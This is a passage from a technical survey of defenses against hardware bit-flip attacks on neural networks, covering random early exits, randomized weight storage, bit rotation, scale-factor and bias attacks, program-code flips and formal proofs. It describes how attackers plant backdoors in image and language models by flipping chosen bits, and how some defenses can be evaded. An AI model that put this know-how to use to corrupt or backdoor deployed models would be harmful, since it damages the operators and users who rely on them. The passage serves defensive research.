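Adding exits enlarges some networks much more than others. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 grew by 13%, from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes. ResNet-32 grew from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes, so the exits take up about two thirds of the protected model. Three copies of the original ResNet-32 would take slightly less space, at 5.7 megabytes, but an attacker can defeat a vote among copies by doubling the number of flips.

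Unlike most defenses, Aegis makes the network faster. On two small computers, an Nvidia Jetson Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, average inference time fell to 46–59% of the original. The saving could be smaller on a server that processes images in batches, because a batch may not finish until its last image exits.

### Early exits in language models

All the bit-flip tests of Aegis used small image classifiers with quantized weights. The designers expect it to work with floating-point weights too, but they did not test this. A test would be useful because floating-point models can fail after very few flips. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of backdoors that an attacker plants while a network is running, describes an earlier attack, OneFlip, that selects one bit in the whole model.

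Nobody appears to have tested whether randomly chosen exits protect a language model from bit flips. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that existing defenses focus on image classifiers or untargeted attacks, and that none is designed for targeted attacks on agents.

Language models with early exits exist, but their design can remove the property that makes Aegis work. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, used a method called Balcony to add exits to two frozen Llama models. Each exit has its own transformer block and normalization layer, but all of them share the model's original output head, so a flipped bit in that head could affect every exit. In Aegis, each exit has its own output head, so a flipped bit in the final head would affect only inputs that reach the last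 layer.

A language model also loses much more accuracy at shallow exits. The table shows results for the Llama-3-8B version, which has 32 layers, on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage.

| Exit after layer | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| 18 | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| 21 | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| 32 (full model) | 79.2% | 62.1% |

Choosing among these four exits with equal probability would give an average accuracy of 63.2% on HellaSwag, 16 points below the full model. A confidence threshold could recover some of this loss by sending harder questions to later exits.

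Thresholds may be unreliable, however. *LEV* (2026), a study of models that can repeat their computation for harder questions, found that shallow exits were overconfident. One model's answers at the first exit were 94.8% correct on the data used to set the threshold but only 78.9% correct on new data, although its confidence was almost the same.

Early exits also complicate text generation, because the deeper layers never compute activations for a token that exits early, and later tokens may need them. A common solution is to copy the activations from the exit into the missing layers. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) reports that this lowers text quality even when each token exits only once its prediction matches the full model's. On a set of dialogue summaries, the score fell by 0.67 points for a small model and 1.24 for a large one, and the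 drop reached 7.99 points on a task with longer outputs.

The random draw also protects less when a model repeats it for every token. If one exit in 16 is corrupted and q is 3, each token has a 19% chance of drawing that exit. Over 20 tokens, the chance of drawing it at least once is 98%. One wrong token can change the rest of an answer, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Drawing the exits once per answer would keep the chance at 19%, but a model that drew the corrupted exit could then use it for the whole answer.

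Requiring several exits to agree might work better. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes methods that stop only when several consecutive exits give the same answer, or when enough exits vote for it. To force an answer, an attacker would then have to corrupt several output heads instead of a single confident head. These methods were designed for speed and accuracy, and they would still fail if the attacker damaged an early layer or an output head that all the exits share.

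## Randomizing how weights are stored and used

Aegis randomly picks an exit for each query, but its weights stay in fixed places, so an attacker can plan an attack on a private copy of the network and know exactly which bits to flip in the deployed one. If the deployed network's weights have been moved, those flips damage the wrong weights, which usually does little harm. *DeepShuffle* (Luo, Rakin and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea, known in security as a moving-target defense, to neural networks.

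### Same answer, different layout

Suppose two hidden units output 2 and 5, and the next layer multiplies them by 0.3 and −0.1. The result is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A program can alter the operations, the positions of the weights or their encoding without changing that result:

| Change | Hidden outputs | Stored weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Add a unit that does nothing | 2, 0, 5 | 0.3, 0, −0.1 | 0.1 |
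| Swap the two units | 5, 2 | −0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reorder the bits inside each weight | 2, 5 | 0.3, −0.1 in a different code | 0.1 |

An attacker who wants to corrupt the weight −0.1 targets the second stored weight. With the extra unit, the bit flip instead hits a weight whose input is zero, and after the swap, it hits 0.3.

Operating systems already randomize where a program's memory regions begin. The 2025 version of ObfusBFA, by Yan and colleagues, contrasts its own technique with this one. Moving a whole region leaves every weight at the same distance from the region's start, so an attacker who finds the model can still count forward to the right weight.

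### Operations that do nothing

ObfusBFA adds useless operations to a network in order to shift everything stored after them. The 2026 version by Yan and colleagues works in four steps:

1. It ranks the weights in the convolutional and linear layers by the size of their gradients and records the positions of the highest-ranked ones. For a quantized network, it temporarily converts each layer back to fractions to compute the gradients.
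2. It inserts a random number of dummy operations before each critical element, and inserts others elsewhere with a preset probability.
3. It searches the altered network for critical positions again. If any of them matches a position on the old list, it draws a new pattern.
4. It loads the altered network and repeats the process periodically, for example every ten minutes.

Drawing a pattern took 0.2 seconds on average.

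A dummy operation can be a whole layer or a single neuron. A dummy layer multiplies the activations by the identity matrix, which leaves them unchanged. A dummy neuron has zero weights and a zero bias, and the next layer multiplies its output by zero.

One flip in a dummy neuron's weights is harmless in a ReLU network. If the flip changes an incoming weight, the next layer still multiplies the neuron's output by zero. If it changes an outgoing weight, that weight's input is zero. Dummy layers are riskier because a flip can change one of the 1s on the diagonal. An 8-bit format would store each 1 as 127, and flipping the top bit gives −1, or about −0.008 after scaling, which almost erases a channel. In FP32, flipping the top exponent bit of a 1 gives infinity. The defense therefore adds some dangerous bits, although the attacker doesn't know where they are.

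In language models, ObfusBFA adds dummy neurons only to the feedforward layers, because changing the attention layers would interfere with the stored activations that the model reuses for each new token. Many recent models have two parallel feedforward layers and multiply their outputs, so ObfusBFA inserts matching dummy neurons in both layers and in the layer that follows.

ObfusBFA also protects program code, where one flipped bit can make a conditional jump take the wrong branch. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a mathematics library, and ran ResNet-50. Only 85 reversals lowered the model's accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. ObfusBFA inserts a random number of do-nothing instructions before the critical jumps to shift their positions.

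### Attacks planned on the original network

Yan and colleagues tested three ResNets on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 on ImageNet and VGG-16 on a set of German traffic signs. The table shows accuracy under an untargeted attack, including results from a second test with more bit flips.

| Network | Flips | Before the attack | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 30 | 85.4% | 11.5% | 82.5% |
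| ResNet-20 | 113 | 85.4% | 10.5% | 80.3% |
| ResNet-32 | 14 | 84.4% | 11.8% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 30 | 85.7% | 19.8% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 75.8% | 0.1% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 156 | 75.8% | 0.1% | 69.5% |
| VGG-16 | 30 | 84.3% | 18.1% | 84.4% |
| VGG-16 | 149 | 84.3% | 6.7% | 80.1% |

Targeted attacks mostly failed too. BitHydra, the last attack in the next table, raises the cost of running a language model. The researchers tried it on two Qwen1.5 models and Llama-2-7B.

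| Attack | Flips | Success without defense | Success with ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA | 3 to 20 | 99.7% to 100% | 0.1% to 21.4% |
| T-BFA, larger budget | 146 to 162 | 100% | 0.1% to 8.2% |
| TBT | 97 to 147 | 77% to 100% | 0% to 8.1% |
| TA-LBF | 9 to 19 | 100% | 0% to 2.7% |
| OneFlip | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| BitHydra | 4 to 30 | 97% to 100% | 0% |

Most of the remaining T-BFA successes are probably chance. When the attack tries to send every image to one class, an undamaged network already puts about 10% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.1% of ImageNet images in that class. The exception is ResNet-32, where the attack still succeeded 21.4% of the time with three bit flips.

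Against attacks on program code, ObfusBFA restored every network to its original accuracy. For example, ResNet-50 had 31.2% accuracy without the defense and 91.67% with it. These tests used only part of each test set. Several baseline accuracies, such as 81.25% and 87.50%, are exact multiples of 1/16, which suggests that some samples were very small.

The weight defense changed clean accuracy by at most 0.02 points. It increased running time by 5.2% to 7.3% in the tests with more flips, although the same paper elsewhere gives an average increase below 1%. Protecting OpenBLAS enlarged the library by at most 0.37%. For the 2025 version, Yan and colleagues report that storage grew by up to 10.69% with TVM, a compiler that turns a network into an executable program.

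### The wrong weight, but still the top bit

These results show that ObfusBFA defeats an attack planned on the original network. To test it against a better-informed attacker, Yan and colleagues also flipped the neighbors of each planned target, up to 11 places away on either side. Accuracy stayed above 74% in every case, and no targeted attack succeeded more than 22.9% of the time.

The search range was too narrow for a demanding test. A dummy filter in one of ResNet-20's narrowest hidden layers has 144 weights, so the weights after it move by at least 144 places. A better attack would try the shifts that whole filters produce. There may be few to try, because the inserted elements make up only 0.5% of ResNet-20's parameters. If that figure counts individual weights, there is room for only a handful of dummy filters. For program code, the researchers tested the shifts that its 16-byte alignment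 makes likely, and found more crashes and timeouts but no loss of accuracy.

A more basic weakness is that dummy neurons move whole weights, so a flip aimed at the top bit of one weight lands on the top bit of another. A truly random flip in an 8-bit weight would hit the top bit only one time in eight. This may be why 156 flips lowered the protected ResNet-50's accuracy by more than six points, while 100 random flips lowered an 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one point in the 2019 tests of progressive bit search.

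This weakness could ruin a floating-point network. Flipping one randomly chosen top exponent bit can be enough to ruin a large language model, so an attacker doesn't need to know which weight the bit belongs to. Yan and colleagues exclude attacks that flip arbitrary bits from ObfusBFA's scope, so a defender who uses it with floating-point weights should protect the top exponent bits separately.

### Shuffling channels every second

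*HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) changes only the positions of the weights. It puts the output channels of one layer in a random order, then rearranges the normalization values and the next layer's inputs to match. Layers that share a shortcut connection get the same order. The network computes the same function and needs no retraining.

An attacker who needs one particular weight only has to guess its place, and a weight in a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs can end up in only about 4,000 places. A layer with 64 channels has 64! possible orders, a 90-digit number, but that count overstates the attacker's difficulty. A single guess is still unlikely to be right, and an attacker who needs a dozen specific weights has to guess right repeatedly.

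Gongye and colleagues assume a strong attacker who can read memory and instantly find where a weight has moved. They estimate that this attacker still needs dozens of seconds to prepare a flip, so they shuffle the weights every second. The margin is smaller but still useful against DeepHammer, which takes about five seconds per flip.

Each shuffle took 2.4 milliseconds for ResNet-20 and 14.4 for ResNet-18, and the number of images processed per second dropped by 0.8% to 1.4%. Large models would be harder to shuffle this often. At the rate measured for ResNet-18, shuffling seven gigabytes of weights would take nearly nine seconds, though a faster program could shorten that time.

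A damaged weight stays damaged when shuffling moves it, and some misdirected flips hit important weights by chance. HammerDodger therefore repeatedly runs 20 known images through the network and compares the class scores with the correct ones. If the scores differ too much, it reloads the model from disk, which takes about 0.2 seconds for ResNet-18.

DeepShuffle shuffles channels in the same way but counters a different fault, which corrupts weights on their way to a reconfigurable chip that several customers share. The attacker needs no copy of the network, because a search program tries faults at different moments and keeps those that do the most damage. Luo and colleagues point out that a single secret shuffle would not stop this, since the search would adapt to the new order. They therefore change the order for every inference, which adds about 3% to the running time because the program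 reads the weights in a different sequence without moving them.

Both methods leave the last layer's outputs in their usual order, so an attacker still knows which weights feed each class score. TBT and TA-LBF attack those weights. Luo and colleagues mention that a program could also shuffle the classes and translate the answer with a lookup table, but they consider this unnecessary. It might be worth doing to defend against targeted attacks.

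### Scrambling word embeddings

A language model's embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each word or part of a word, is a similar target. *TrojBits* (Al Ghanim, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) flips bits in the rows of rare words so that those words trigger a backdoor. On a news classifier, 90 flips in one row made the attack succeed every time.

One proposed defense is to scramble the order of the rows. The program would need a table that links each word to its new row. An attacker who flips bits in the old location would then alter the row for a different word and would not know which word to use as the trigger. However, an innocent user might type that word and get a wrong answer.

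Al Ghanim and colleagues discuss this idea but report no measurements. It may work better than they suggest, because flips calculated for one row produce different values in another and may not create a working trigger. If they do create one, an attacker who can query the model could look for it by trying the entries in the model's vocabulary (about 30,000 in BERT). The table that links words to rows would also need protection.

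The defense they did measure replaces the embeddings of rare words with those of words that signal the class the defender wants to protect. It cut the attack's success rate from 96.5% to 61.1% on movie reviews and from 94.0% to 24.3% on news. This change to the model is fixed rather than random.

### Moving the bits inside a weight

Randomizing the encoding addresses the weakness that dummy neurons and channel shuffles share. RREC (Yan et al., 2025) rotates the bits of a weight by a random amount. For example, rotating 11010111 (−41) left by three places gives 10111110. An attacker who flips the first stored bit then changes the weight by 16 steps instead of 128.

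If every weight has its own secret rotation, a flip hits the most significant bit one time in eight and changes the weight by 32 steps on average. If damage grows in proportion to the change, an attacker would then need about four times as many flips. The reported gain is larger. In a ResNet-20 comparison that draws on several papers, Yan and colleagues list RREC as raising the number of attack rounds by 1,452%, or about 15 times, while adding 5.8% to the running time. Gongye and colleagues say that what appears to be the same method also retrains the network, which could explain some of the difference.

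Hiding the weights' values alone would not help. Many encryption schemes combine data with secret random bits using exclusive-or, which reverses each data bit where the secret bit is 1. Flipping a stored bit therefore still flips the same bit of the decoded weight.

### What the attacker must not learn

The 2025 ObfusBFA paper by Yan and colleagues appeals to Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. In a moving-target defense, the key is the current random draw. The table shows how long each scheme must keep its draw secret.

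| Scheme | What changes | How often | If the attacker can read memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObfusBFA | Operations, which shift the weights | At each load and about every 10 minutes | Fails if the attack takes less than 10 minutes |
| HammerDodger | Order of channels | Every second | Still works if a flip takes longer than a second |
| DeepShuffle | Order in which the program reads the weights | Every inference | Works only if the attacker can't react within one inference |
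| Scrambled embeddings | Order of rows | When the program scrambles them again | Fails |
| RREC | Order of bits in a weight | When the program encodes them again | Fails if the memory reveals the rotations |

RREC's rotation may be easy to find if every weight in a layer shares it. Small integers start with several identical bits (21 is 00010101, for example), and a shared rotation moves those bits to the same new position in every weight.

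Dummy neurons and shuffles depend heavily on secrecy because they don't make the network itself more robust. The network keeps the same working weights, so progressive bit search on the deployed copy should need about as few flips as on the original. By contrast, the fixed rotation in *Rotated Robustness* raises the number of flips needed even when the attacker has the deployed weights and their gradients.

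Dummy operations, scrambled rows and rotated bits can still help against an attacker who knows the method but not the random choices it made, as long as the attack depends on particular weights or bits. Only HammerDodger's design assumes that the attacker can also discover those choices.

Yan and colleagues exclude attackers who can read or write the program's memory, arguing that such attackers wouldn't need bit flips. But an attacker who can only read the memory would still need them. The researchers also argue that an attacker who filters out the randomness would learn only the original layout, which is already public. However, the attacker needs the current layout, and the same observations might reveal it. In their one test of this, an existing attack that infers a model from its hardware activity recovered bit locations with only 0.7% accuracy.

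They consider ten minutes between refreshes safe because Rowhammer can take hours. But DeepHammer could make about 120 flips in ten minutes after its preparation, so the interval is short enough only if each new layout forces the attacker to repeat most of that preparation.

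## Accuracy, memory and speed costs compared

Researchers have tested most of these defenses on different networks, with different attacks and flip budgets, which makes them hard to rank. One exception is the 2021 RA-BNN paper, in which Rakin and colleagues compare six versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, each under progressive bit search. The last column below follows from the size of each network.

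| Version | Clean accuracy | Flips needed | Weight memory (8-bit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit baseline | 91.7% | 20 | 1 |
| Clustering | 90.0% | 42 | 1 |
| Network 16 times as large | 93.7% | 49 | 16 |
| Weight reconstruction | 88.8% | 79 | about 1 |
| Binary weights | 89.0% | 89 | 0.13 |
| RA-BNN | 90.2% | 2,519 | 0.9 |

Only RA-BNN's lead is too large to be chance, because repeated runs on a single network can differ by a factor of four and the other defenses improve by a factor of 2.1 to 4.5. RA-BNN's figure fell to 1,150 flips in the 2025 version, but that is still 23 times a budget of 50 flips.

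Enlarging the network adds the least robustness for the extra memory it uses, though it is the only option that raises clean accuracy. An attack would need about 40 flips to succeed against three copies of the baseline whose outputs are combined by vote, which takes three times the memory. It needs 49 flips against the larger network, which takes 16 times the memory.

The team that designed RA-BNN made the comparison. They cite an earlier paper for each rival method but do not make clear whether they reran the attacks. At least one figure has outside support, since Park and colleagues needed an average of 38.7 flips against clustered versions of the same network.

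### Accuracy on harder tasks

Wang and colleagues measured how much four defenses reduce accuracy on the same networks. Each figure below is the average drop for ResNet-32 and VGG-16, in percentage points.

| Data | Binary weights | RA-BNN | Fixed exits | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
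| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 7.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Binary networks lose the most accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, so results on CIFAR-10, where researchers run most attacks, understate the loss. Aegis loses less because it keeps the original weights, though the Aegis team included its own defense in this comparison. The two defenses also protect against different attacks, RA-BNN mainly against untargeted ones and Aegis mainly against targeted ones.

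### All the families

The next table lists how each family of defenses affects accuracy, memory and speed. Different rows come from different tests, so a smaller number does not necessarily mean a smaller effect. Memory is relative to FP32 in the first row, to 8-bit weights in the next four, and to the unprotected network in the rest. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Defense | Retraining | Clean accuracy lost | Memory | Running time | Tested against | Largest model |
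|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | No | 0.1 points (VGG-11) | −75% | – | Random, physical and chosen flips | 14 billion weights |
| Binary weights | From scratch | 1.3 to 11.2 points | −88% | – | Untargeted and targeted attacks | VGG-16 |
| RA-BNN | From scratch | 1.2 to 8.2 points | −74% to −10% | – | Untargeted and targeted attacks | 73 million weights |
| Ternary weights | From scratch | – | about −75% | – | Stuck memory cells | 3 billion weights |
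| Lookup tables | From scratch | – | −97% (one network) | – | Random flips | Tiny classifiers |
| Clustering | Yes | about 1 to 6 points | None | None | Untargeted and targeted attacks | ResNet-18 |
| Activation bounds | Profiling or a short extra stage | None with Ranger | up to +5% | +2% to +11% | Random faults, flipped biases | 7.6 billion weights |
| Rotation (RoR) | No | Almost none | up to +0.6% | +0.5% to +14% | Random flips, untargeted attacks | 12 billion weights |
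| Rewiring (FaR) | No, but up to 237 hours of search | 0.1 to 2 points | +1% to +9% | +2.5% or less on small models, +51% to +759% on language models | Untargeted and adaptive attacks | 12 billion weights |
| Copies of selected bits or channels | No | Almost none | 0% to +25% for top bits | up to about +23% for channels | Random flips, up to ten chosen flips | ViT-B/16, GPT-2 |
| Random exits (Aegis) | Exits only | 0.3 to 2.0 points | +13% to +221% | −54% to −41% | Targeted, adaptive and untargeted attacks | VGG-16 |
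| Randomized storage (ObfusBFA) | No | up to 0.02 points | up to +11% | up to +7.3% | Attacks planned on the original layout | 7 billion weights |

The missing running times matter most for RA-BNN. On hardware that can't exploit one-bit arithmetic, a grown network could be several times slower than the 8-bit network it replaces because it has so many more weights.

The last column largely reflects whether a defense requires retraining. The defenses tested against chosen flips in billion-weight models are all applied to a network that is already trained, whereas the binary designs that resisted thousands of flips have only been trained as image classifiers. Aegis falls between the two because it adds exits that must be trained. According to Wang and colleagues, training them costs less than a tenth as much as training the original network if the defender accepts a loss of about two points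 of accuracy.

### Defenses that help or hinder each other

A defender might want several of these protections at once, but training a network for one kind of robustness can weaken another. Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *RESQ*, measured this for two kinds: resistance to altered input images and tolerance of random bit flips. They did not test flips chosen by an attacker. Their method starts from an ordinary trained network and adds three stages:

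1. Train the network to give similar scores for an image and for a copy with the lowest bits of each pixel removed. This makes it less sensitive to small changes in the image.
2. Find the layers with the largest gradients and freeze them. Flip random bits in the other layers while training those layers to give the same outputs with and without the flips.
3. Search for a bit width that meets set targets for accuracy and fault tolerance, quantize the weights, and store three copies of the top bits.

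On ResNet-18, the first stage made the network less tolerant of flips. The second recovered part of the lost tolerance and also made the network more resistant to altered images, so the conflict ran in only one direction. The researchers froze the most sensitive layers to keep the second stage from undoing the first, but they report no run without freezing, so its contribution is unknown.

The table compares quantized networks with and without the method. The error rates and the size of the image changes differ between networks.

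| Network | Accuracy at the highest bit error rate | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 10.0% → 14.0% | 36.9% → 50.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 10.0% → 74.7% | 42.0% → 52.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.2% → 93.7% | 58.4% → 86.4% |
| Swin-Tiny (image transformer) | 44.5% → 62.5% | 33.8% → 35.3% |

ResNet-18's large gain at a bit error rate of 1% probably comes mostly from the third stage, because the network was still below its starting point after the second. At that rate, a vote among three copies gets a top bit wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But an attacker can defeat the vote by flipping the same bit in two copies, so the gain is weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks.

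The method's effect on clean accuracy is unclear. In one set of results, ResNet-18 falls from 92.8% to 91.7% over the whole process, but another set gives 91.7% for the unprotected network and 92.8% for the protected one. Swin-Tiny fell from 85.3% to 73.1% in the first set, which is hard to reconcile with Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues' conclusion that the method does not sacrifice accuracy.

Other combinations have to be judged from how the defenses work. Clustering and range checks probably conflict, because a range check needs unused values at the ends of the 8-bit range and clustering moves typical weights closer to those ends. Rotation and activation bounds should work better together, because rotation removes the outliers that force a bound to be loose. A single tight bound could then cover a whole layer.

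Binary weights and Aegis's random exits offset each other's weaknesses, since attacks on the last layer defeat binary networks and Aegis makes the network depend less on that layer. Nobody appears to have tested the two together, and the combination would work only if the exits stayed hard to corrupt. The TBT attack needed about a quarter as many flips on a binary network as on an ordinary one, so exits with binary weights might be just as easy to corrupt.

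Randomized storage does not change what the network computes, so it could be combined with almost any of the other methods. The program would have to move per-channel data, such as activation bounds and rotation plans, along with the weights. After each shuffle, it would also have to update any stored checksum that depends on the order of the weights.

### The numbers outside the weights

Designers tend to protect the values that published attacks target. *DeepNcode* (2024), for example, covers 4-bit and 8-bit quantized networks because they are the most common targets in the literature. Attackers have since moved to values that most defenses don't protect.

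Scale factors are one such target, because changing one scale alters every weight that shares it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, used this to plant backdoors in five quantized image transformers. With 50 flips, their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model, while earlier attacks mostly stayed below 80%. It did at least as well as the best earlier attack with 8 to 20 times fewer flips.

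Abumandour and colleagues attacked the biases and normalization parameters of four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, at least 81.5% of attempts on each model reduced it to guessing within 64 bit flips. The same number of flips spread at random over the whole model did so in at most 12.5% of attempts.

Lower-precision weights gave no protection, because these values keep their wide format even when the weights are stored in fewer bits. The attack succeeded in 96% of attempts on Llama-3.2-3B with either 6-bit or 4-bit weights, and in at least 94.6% on small ResNets at the same precisions.

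Shuffling the values within these small arrays may not help much either, because a flip anywhere in them works for the attacker. For the same reason, the attack still worked when the network's values changed. Four of six convolutional networks dropped to chance accuracy in every run, even though the owner kept training them during the attack.

Protecting these values need not take much memory in a large model. They make up less than 0.04% of the parameter bits in the four language models, so storing 101 copies of each, enough to withstand 50 flips, would add under 4% to memory. Scale factors can be more numerous. With one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights of 8 bits each, two extra copies of each scale would add about 3%, but 100 extra copies would more than double the model's size. Copies also add proportionally more memory to small networks. In one speech classifier, the high-precision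 arrays hold 9.7% of all parameter bits.

A defense's own data, such as activation bounds, confidence thresholds, rotation plans or lists of protected weights, need the same care, and so does any second network it uses. Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve, which runs a smaller checker network beside the main one and repeats the calculation when the two disagree. After 20 bit flips in each network, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs, up from 9% in normal use. Repeating the calculation did not help because the main network was still damaged.

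### Flips in the program itself

Every defense of stored numbers relies on the program that uses them being intact. In *BITSHIELD*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it isn't, using 13 image classifiers compiled into stand-alone programs. They flipped every bit of the program code in turn, restoring each before the next. On average, 2.9% of the bits could each reduce the classifier to guessing when flipped. That was between 11,588 and 45,369 bits per program. About four fifths of these flips also made the classifier give most images the same label.

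The researchers found no notable benefit from quantization, though their counts are more mixed. Quantizing GoogLeNet and DenseNet121 cut the number of dangerous bits by more than half, while quantizing ResNet50 raised it. Every quantized program still had more than 11,000 dangerous bits. Binary or rotated weights would be unlikely to help, because a weight format can't fix an instruction that skips a calculation.

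Compiling a network also rules out some defenses. Chen, Yuan and colleagues report that current compilers can't build Aegis, because its path through the network changes from query to query. Checksums work in a compiled program, but a single flip in the comparison code can disable them.

BitShield monitors the network for unusual behavior that suggests damaged weights or code. To protect this check, it uses a checksum of the program code as a key that unlocks the numbers the check needs. If an attacker changes the code, the key is wrong and the check raises an alarm. BitShield stopped 97.5% of attempts by three kinds of attacker with full knowledge of the system, and it added 2.5% to the running time. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it could work with any weight format the compiler supports.

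### Proofs instead of attack trials

When an attack fails, it shows only that one search did not find damaging bits. A better search might. A formal proof covers every flip in a stated class, whatever method the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues obtain such proofs by examining one weight or bias at a time:

1. List the values that flips could give it. A 4-bit weight of −1, for example, can become 7, −5, −3 or −2 after one flip.
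2. Replace the separate values with one negative range and one non-negative range, and calculate the lowest and highest output each unit could produce for any value in them.
3. If the correct answer still wins in the worst case, the weight is safe. If not, split the range in half and try again, since narrower ranges give tighter estimates.
4. Pass any unresolved weights to an exact solver, which either completes the proof or finds a flip that changes the answer.

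An 8-bit weight has 162 possible patterns of up to four flips. For a sample of weights from 8-bit networks, checking each pattern separately took about 488 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 15 hours using ranges.

Each test in the next table checked whether bit flips in any one weight or bias could change the result for a given image or range of inputs.

| Networks | Weights and biases | Tests settled |
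|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers, 10 to 50 units per layer | 8,000 to 52,000 | 2,160 of 2,160 |
| Digit classifiers, 100 units per layer, ReLU | 110,000 and 130,000 | 632 of 720 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | – | 147 of 165 |

The remaining tests reached the one-hour time limit. For networks with more than about 130,000 parameters, Zhang and colleagues checked only a sample of the parameters. In the largest network, they checked about 1,100 of 6.1 million. Even if those are proved safe, a bit flip in one of the others might still change the network's answer.

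Only 14 of the 147 settled tests on the collision-avoidance networks ended in a proof of robustness. In the other 133, flips of up to four bits in a single parameter could break a safety property that the intact network satisfied. For small digit classifiers with 8-bit weights and one flip allowed, the tool found a damaging flip in 69 of 120 tests, each on one image. These weaknesses are certain, but an attack trial could have missed them.

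The guarantees are still far from covering a realistic attack. ResNet-18 has about 90 times as many weights as the largest network checked in full, and an attacker would normally change more than one of them. A network with 130,000 parameters has over eight billion pairs of parameters, and each further flip multiplies the number of combinations. The proofs also treat scale factors as fixed and assume that biases use the same narrow format as the weights, so they don't cover the wide biases that Abumandour and colleagues attacked.

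In small networks, the method may be more useful for deciding what to protect. Between 98.0% and 99.9% of the collision-avoidance parameters were provably safe on their own, so a defender could store extra copies of only the rest. Unlike a ranking by gradients, this selection is guaranteed to include every parameter that is dangerous by itself, within the inputs and flips covered by the proof, but it can miss parameters that do damage only in combination.
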